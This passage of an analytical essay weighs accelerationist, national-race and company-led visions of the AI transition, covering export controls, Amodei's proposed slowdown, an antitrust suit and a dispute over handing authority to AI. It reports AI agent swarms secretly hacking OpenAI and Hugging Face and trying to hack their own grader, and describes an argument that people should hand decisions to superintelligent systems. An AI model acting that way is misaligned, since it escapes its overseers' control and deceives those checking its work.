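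Bostrom's conclusions also differ somewhat from what accelerationists want. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the system itself to study, so for many settings of his model the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. But a company that paused would risk losing its customers to one that didn't. Pausing would probably require an agreement among competitors or a government order, and the tech right distrusts both. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes.

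The models count only people who are alive now. Bostrom left future generations for later work, but notes his earlier result that very long delays can be best if future generations count. A LessWrong comment, apparently by Bostrom, says that its writer would not endorse the existing-people view overall. Among the living, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one, so an old person and a young one could agree on every fact and still want different launch dates. People don't always follow their self-interest, however. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, attacks Bostrom's paper as a case for an acceleration he finds "abhorrent".

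### Fixing dangers as they appear

Andreessen argues that AI won't cause human extinction because it is code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He takes misuse more seriously. He accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but says that what they would do with it is already illegal and that defenders can use the same tools against them. Stopping the spread of AI altogether, he argues, would require governments to watch every computer.

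Huang has lately been among the loudest critics of warnings about AI. In September, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he called forecasts of doom "hurtful". Sacks has been more moderate. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. More recently he has worried that a company might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called a recipe for Frankenstein. Andreessen had cited *Frankenstein* as the kind of myth that stops people from thinking clearly about technology, so two of the camp's leading figures disagree about whether losing control of AI is a real possibility.

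Events in the summer of 2026 make the toaster comparison harder to defend, because they were a problem whether or not the AI agents involved were alive. According to McQue, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without alerting anyone.

Sacks replies that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so after the Hugging Face episode it was "simply good business" for companies to give up some power for reliability. This is plausible for faults that customers can see and everyone can survive. The argument is less reassuring for a system that could hide its faults or stop people from correcting them, because the market would have no chance to respond.

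### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Andreessen took his account of regulation from an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win, and he cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew even bigger. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a podcast that year that large AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel".

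The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound but incomplete. Lawyers, audits and approvals cost much the same whether a company is large or small. A $5 million audit would ruin a start-up with $3 million in the bank but barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* also describes the danger that lawmakers who don't understand the technology may seek advice from the companies they mean to regulate. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites a precedent from aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline for 40 years.

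Sacks has aimed the charge mainly at Anthropic, which he accused in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers slow down together, let outside evaluators into their offices and accept audits required by law. Amodei also wanted the government to mediate or enable the companies' discussions, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement for evaluators. Sacks replied that the two companies were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, and he told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval system. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length.

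Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". This part of the advice is hard to follow because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted the government involved.

Congress could spare most start-ups by requiring audits only of developers that spend more than a certain amount on computing. Townhall argues that such a threshold would still hurt challengers, and that Meta is the most exposed because its open models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But Meta could afford an audit, since Townhall also reports that it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. An approval system that delayed releases for months would be a more serious burden, even for Meta.

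The charge also has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Andreessen admits that Baptists may be right even when they serve as cover for bootleggers. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. The accusers have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to Time's *Marc Andreessen*, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Huang's reassurances for the same reason.

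Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue companies for the harm their products do. Europe has already chosen to make liability strict for standalone software from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents without making them wait for an official's permission. However, it compensates people only after they have been harmed, and no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions. It also may not favour start-ups, since a large company can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one.

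These positions reflect a disagreement about power. *Taxi driver*, a Substack essay, contrasts people who think AI is "too dangerous to distribute" with those who think it is "too dangerous to centralize", and notes that the United States treats firearms as both. Guarding against both dangers requires rules that limit large companies as well as small ones.

Some who share the accelerationists' aims criticise them for offering no such rules. Leicht's *Failing the Future* argues that by opposing nearly every law, accelerationists have left others to write the ones that will eventually pass. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded by Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backs candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. Leicht doubts the group will ever become more moderate, and wants other funders to support politicians who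 are friendly to AI but willing to regulate it. Leicht admits having no ready answer for a moderate to give when a rival says AI puts American lives and jobs at risk.

### Plenty without paid work

Andreessen thinks AI will create jobs. He argues that when machines make goods more cheaply, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire workers to make them. Workers who use the machines also produce more, so employers compete for them by offering higher pay. Huang made a similar case alongside the US commerce secretary. According to *'AI will not wipe out jobs'*, a report by India.com, he called predictions of widespread job losses "nonsense" and said that AI would automate tasks while the purpose of each job remained.

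Both arguments work well if AI can do only some of what people do. Andreessen also considers the case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He writes that prices would fall almost to zero, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would employ as many people and AI systems as they could. If AI took the new jobs too, the cycle would repeat, in what he calls "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

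The argument is weakest where it assumes that entrepreneurs will hire people. An entrepreneur who can get any new task done more cheaply by a machine has little reason to employ a person, however strong the demand. Some jobs would probably survive because customers want a human being, or because computing power is scarce and better used elsewhere, but those jobs might not pay a living wage. Someone with no income could not buy even very cheap goods, and land would still cost money even if software became free.

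People could have plenty without paid work, but they would need some other claim on what the machines produce, such as shares, public ownership or payments from the state. Andreessen responds to worries about inequality by arguing that sellers get richest by reaching the largest market, so everyone ends up with the product. That has been true of phones and chatbots, but their buyers had wages to spend. OpenAI seems to recognize this problem. Leicht reports that the company's 2026 industrial policy blueprint takes up ideas such as transfer payments and a shorter working week, which would require governments to do much more than stay out of the way.

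### Goods that plenty cannot multiply

Some goods, which the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, are valuable partly because other people don't have them. AI could design a better house for every family, but it couldn't give every family the best view in town or put every child at the top of the class. If ordinary goods became almost free, people might spend more of their money competing for positional goods, which would make the competition more expensive without increasing the number of people who get them.

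Andreessen quotes Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are endless, and takes it to mean that there will always be work. But if many of those wants are to be ahead of someone else, growth could continue forever and leave people about as dissatisfied with their position as before. An accelerationist could answer that a richer society has more ways to win respect, since a person who will never be rich or famous may still be the best chess player in the neighbourhood. This probably helps, but not much with political influence, because one person's larger share leaves less for everyone else.

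Health is different because a cure for cancer is worth just as much to a patient when everyone else can have it too. The patient also doesn't need a job to benefit, as long as someone pays for the treatment.

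## National advantage over rival powers

Many on the American tech right want abundance, but they also want the United States to reach it before China does. People who put national advantage first think a good outcome means their own country, or an alliance of democracies, leads in AI and sets the terms on which others use it. They most fear that a rival will do so instead. They generally want national leaders to make the big decisions, and many would accept less caution to move faster.

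The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the Trump administration's fullest account of this vision. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both wealth and military strength, and it compares the contest to the space race. The comparison is awkward because everyone could see who reached the moon first, but the plan doesn't define victory in AI.

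### Three aims behind one slogan

Some people use "winning" to mean market share. The White House wanted American companies to export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an "AI alliance", so that those countries wouldn't depend on China. It also favoured open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because they could become global standards.

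Others define advantage as military superiority. The same plan includes high-security data centres for the armed forces and a policy of denying adversaries advanced computing power. The strongest version of this aim is the dominance doctrine, in which the leading country could disarm all the others.

Others want a lead so that they can negotiate limits. Amadori and colleagues describe a hope that democracies allied with the United States will stay ahead and then use diplomatic pressure to bring other governments into a non-proliferation regime. People who hope for this regard China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict that the alliance will win.

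These aims often conflict. An exporter needs foreign customers, while a general may want to keep the best systems secret. Neither has to be willing to stop at some point, but anyone who wants a treaty does.

### Selling chips to China or withholding them

Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but that they use the phrase to justify contradictory policies. Safety advocates and traditional national-security hawks want to deny China advanced chips, while the tech right wants to sell them liberally so that Chinese developers keep building on American technology.

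The Trump administration has both restricted chip exports to China and allowed some sales. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and a rule followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips needed independent testing and carried a 25% tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies had responded to earlier bans by developing their own chips, and that officials thought selling them an older American chip might slow that effort without giving up the US lead.

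By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two manufacturers had asked to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, among the intended buyers. On 16 November the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

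Neither policy has clearly worked. Supporters of selling expect Chinese companies to become dependent on American chips, but the Chinese government restricts H200 imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Denial depends on export controls keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers, but The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

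### Trump's refusal to slow down

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that he also called supporters of a slowdown "treasonists".

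Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump uses that term for AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. At the end of the summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him giving that lead as a reason not to share: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

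On 19 November, Trump acknowledged to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that day that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and a more general Chinese one, which referred to keeping AI under human control.

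Over these ten weeks Trump went from dismissing the danger to discussing it with the country he was racing. But the agreements cover communication and military use, and none would slow the development of more capable systems on either side.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

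The government was apparently worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could let people use the models for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the legal grounds, including the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The law firm found some factual basis for that fear, but no precedent for a rule covering every foreigner worldwide. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

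On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

These were surprising steps for an administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The motive is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic, although OpenAI could negotiate and Anthropic received an order.

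Whatever the motive, the episode shows how the pursuit of national advantage can conflict with rapid development. An official who wants military superiority has a reason to keep a powerful model from foreigners, even if selling it to them could increase American market share. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

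### China's stated vision

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as an "international public good" and does not mention a race. It calls on countries to share open-source technology, remove barriers to trade in it, and respect one another's sovereignty. It also calls for richer countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure and training, and for the United Nations to be the main forum for making rules. For safety, it proposes risk testing, stricter rules for riskier systems, and ways to trace misuse.

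In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised 5,000 training places over five years. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, which fits poorly with the plan of a year earlier.

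Within China, the government's emphasis is on putting AI to use. The 2025 plan covers factories, hospitals, schools and farms, and calls for public bodies to be "leaders and pacesetters" in adopting the technology. The government calls this spread of AI through the economy "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet such targets without having the world's best model. In its own plan, the White House blamed slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, for holding back AI's benefits.

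The Chinese documents are better evidence of the terms China offers other governments than of what its leaders would do with a large lead. Diplomats wrote the plan for foreign readers, and fewer technology barriers would benefit a country that faces American export controls. Giving models away can also win market share abroad.

### Europe and the middle powers

The European Union has tried to lead on AI by regulating it. The stated purpose of its AI Act of 2024 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU also wants to depend less on foreign suppliers and is planning large computing centres where European companies could train their own models.

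Most countries don't expect to build frontier models. Their governments tend to want reliable access to these models, some influence over the rules, and a way to avoid choosing between the superpowers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant computing companies.

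These governments gained a practical reason to worry in June, when foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight because American officials feared misuse by China and Russia. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) discusses what American control over access means for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to control the AI it relies on. A government that wanted to avoid another cutoff might choose an open model it can run on its own computers, and that model could easily be Chinese. An order meant to protect American advantage may therefore have made the American alliance less attractive to join.

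### Testing the race argument

The case for racing depends on four premises: there is a race, someone can win it, the winner can control what it builds, and the winner will use its lead well.

Companies are competing to build superintelligence, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba alongside Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for it. The evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards it is weaker. If China's leaders mainly want factories and hospitals to use AI, an American sprint could start the race it was meant to win. But American planners can't rely on China's published plans, because a government that sought a decisive lead would have good reason to hide that goal.

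Some of these aims are harder to imagine achieving than others. A company can lose its market share within a few years. A military lead lasts only if rivals can't copy or steal the technology, and signs that Chinese developers used banned chips suggest that this would be hard to prevent. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that a small lead would keep growing, but a nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have a reason to attack the leader's programme before it was too late.

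The third premise matters most, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds it. Sam Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump's idea that winning would help with the risks is plausible if the leading country uses some of its lead to work on safety, but he has refused to slow down. Vice President JD Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop. He seems to concede that some systems aren't worth building even in a race, but a company that stopped alone would give up its lead.

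The June order is a small piece of evidence about whether the government would use the lead well. Officials sent it as a private letter, and S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such review was required. Governments often act this way in what they see as emergencies, and officials reversed the decision within three weeks. But customers could sue and Anthropic could object in public. A government with a decisive lead in superintelligence would have much less reason to heed lawsuits or public objections.

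### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Supporters of racing reply that if one country holds back, the other will develop advanced AI first. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

This is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause, especially if the rival is close behind and careless, but a weaker objection to a short one. If the United States leads by a year, American developers could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead, as long as nobody stole their work.

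The reply also depends on how bad it would be for the rival to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing gives a country a 90% chance of being first, but whoever is first then has a 20% chance of losing control. Restraint lowers these chances to 60% and 10%. If a safe victory for one's own country scores 100 and losing control scores 0, racing has the higher expected score only if a safe victory for the rival scores below about 64.

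| Score for a rival's safe victory | Expected score from racing | Expected score from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 54 |
| 50 | 76 | 72 |
| 80 | 78 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |

Racing is better than restraint only if a rival's safe victory scores below about 64. A careless rival strengthens the case for racing, because the break-even score would rise to about 86 if the rival would lose control 30% of the time whatever the first country did.

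An agreement to slow down together would avoid much of this problem, and Altman asked the American government for help with international coordination. Such an agreement would need inspections that both sides trusted, and the incident channel is at most a first step. Trump's stated reason for not opening up is that the United States is ahead. A country that fell behind would also have a reason to refuse limits, since they could make its disadvantage permanent. If leaders reason this way whether they are ahead or behind, a lead will never produce the negotiated limits that some people hope to get from it.

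### If a rival built a benign superintelligence first

Suppose Chinese developers build the first superintelligence and it does what they intend. They use it to cure diseases everywhere and leave other countries free to govern themselves. Few people would defend scoring this outcome at zero, which would make it as bad as humanity losing control of AI. It should relieve people who want American leadership for the sake of safety, freedom and prosperity, but it would still be a loss for anyone who wants that leadership for its own sake.

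A supporter of racing can answer that nobody would know beforehand that the rival was benign, which is a good reason to prefer one's own side. The White House plan has federal researchers test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and a government that censors its citizens today might censor them more thoroughly with better AI. But other countries face the same uncertainty about an American victory, and their citizens can't vote in American elections.

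Someone who cares about self-government can also reasonably count a rival's victory as a serious loss even if the rival treated everyone well, because people elsewhere would live well only as long as it chose to let them and would have no way to hold it to account. But about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and an American victory would put them in the same position. Applied consistently, this objection supports limits that keep any government, including one's own, from gaining a decisive lead.

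## A transition managed by the leading AI companies

Whichever country leads in AI, private companies will probably build its most advanced systems, and they have their own idea of a good outcome. The frontier developers expect to build superintelligence, keep it safe under some public oversight, and spread its benefits widely. Besides catastrophe, they most fear that someone less careful will build it first. They would leave most technical decisions to their own experts, within limits that governments set. They say they would accept slower progress and lower profits for the sake of safety, but they rarely offer to stop trying to build superintelligence.

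### What the companies say they want

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written the fullest account of such a transition, and his emphasis has changed a good deal in two years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was mostly about benefits. Its forecast for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, as summarised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even If We Win the AI Game, We Still Lose*, included cures for most diseases, a boom bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the spread of liberal democracy. The forecast assumed that people had already dealt with the dangers.

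Amodei addressed those dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Quartz counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling the arrival of such AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". His remedies included a written constitution for AI models, constant monitoring, and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

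In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is more specific about who is in charge. In the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A faithful model tries to work out what people want rather than just obeying their words. When helping someone compare job offers, for example, it may assume from earlier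 remarks that the person wants predictable hours, but it should make that assumption visible so the person can correct it.

Anthropic puts more weight on giving its model, Claude, a good character, whereas OpenAI mostly gives its models principles to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October revision widened this gap, partly because OpenAI dropped passages about loving humanity and being curious. A model that faithfully follows instructions may be only as good as the people giving them. A model with a strong character might refuse an immoral order, but it might also refuse a reasonable one, and its makers would have to hope they had shaped its character well.

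The other large companies promise different things. In his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg says Meta wants everyone to have a superintelligence to pursue their own goals, and contrasts this with rivals who he says would automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on a dole. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" the same year, which would have limited autonomy and focus on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety concentrates on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment. Suleyman's proposal differs most from the rest, because specialised systems might deliver many of the medical benefits without a general superintelligence.

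### How much say the public would have

All these plans give the public some role, usually a small one. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with about 1,000 Americans.

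Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses such surveys as close to market research, since the companies decide whether to use the answers and never ask whether they should build AGI at all. I think this criticism is fair to the surveys but less fair to Amodei's wider position, because he told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" of the technology by several elected governments, though he thought it would take years.

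In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In a February podcast quoted by Obsolete, he suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it now because legislatures are so slow. If AI does move too fast for legislatures, the companies will make most of the decisions by default, even if they sincerely prefer not to.

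### Why careful people might build it anyway

Several companies and at least two countries can build very capable AI, so a careful company that stayed out would only leave the work to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that how likely people are to lose control of a model depends on how its makers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the danger is not a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

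On this view, a careful company makes its own systems safer and also sets off what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

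One objection is that every careful company that builds AI adds another competitor. The field's history supports this. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and all three are now racing. Amodei largely concedes this, writing that a leading company has the most influence on others but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its record justifies the strategy.

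Whether the reply works depends on how much the careful company changes its rivals' behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the careful company stays out of the race. If the company joins, the risk is 10% if it finishes first, but 25% if a rival does, because its entry makes the others hurry. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If haste also raised its own risk to 15%, it would need more than a one-in-two chance. But if its example lowered its rivals' risk to 18%, joining would help even if the company had no chance of finishing first.

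There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's precautions. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same within a day. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, and the argument depends on rivals copying the larger sacrifices too. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is an important promise, but the company sold shares to the public in November, and its new investors will have a strong interest in the company deciding that AI can be built safely.

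### The September slowdown

Amodei proposed the slowdown on 12 September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the news. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

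His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

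Under this plan, companies would continue training models but spend longer on safety between advances. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little use in the six-month pause demanded in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable defence of his timing, though supporters of the pause could answer that it might have allowed more time for both politics and research.

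Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei the same day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, despite his support, thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not address Amodei's first worry, because AI systems that a company keeps to itself can still help build the next ones.

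Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state-run *China Daily* replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States tried to hold it back. Amodei could say that a secure lead would allow the United States to slow down, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept an arrangement designed to keep them behind.

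### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a California federal court, asking to represent subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to slow down together and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, was also worried about AI's dangers, and said it "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies controlled its safety.

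The plaintiffs said they had no objection to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that they also cited a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs used the statement as evidence of early coordination, but if it is true, it also undermines their preferred remedy of companies slowing down individually, because a company that does so will fall behind while its competitors continue. The remaining option is government action, but President Trump had just called the danger a hoax.

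On 29 September, Trump got the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, to sign a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

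In November Amodei asked for a law instead. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. A law would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that never volunteered. It would also restrict Anthropic's use of Claude to develop new models, which the company already relies on. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports from the company's share-offering documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version "directly accelerates development of the next". For the speed limit to be credible, someone will have to decide how much of this to allow, and so far Amodei hasn't said what the limit should be.

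### The November dispute over handover

A slower transition could still end with AI in charge. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that many at Anthropic expected a handover, in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer once statistics show the cars are safer.

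Rival executives had been attacking the idea for weeks without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

The day the report came out, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his statement in full. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thought this argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished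 governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he had mixed views about automating. He thought automation would save many lives, but he might limit it where it would destroy jobs too quickly, speed up AI research dangerously, or take over things people would rather do themselves.

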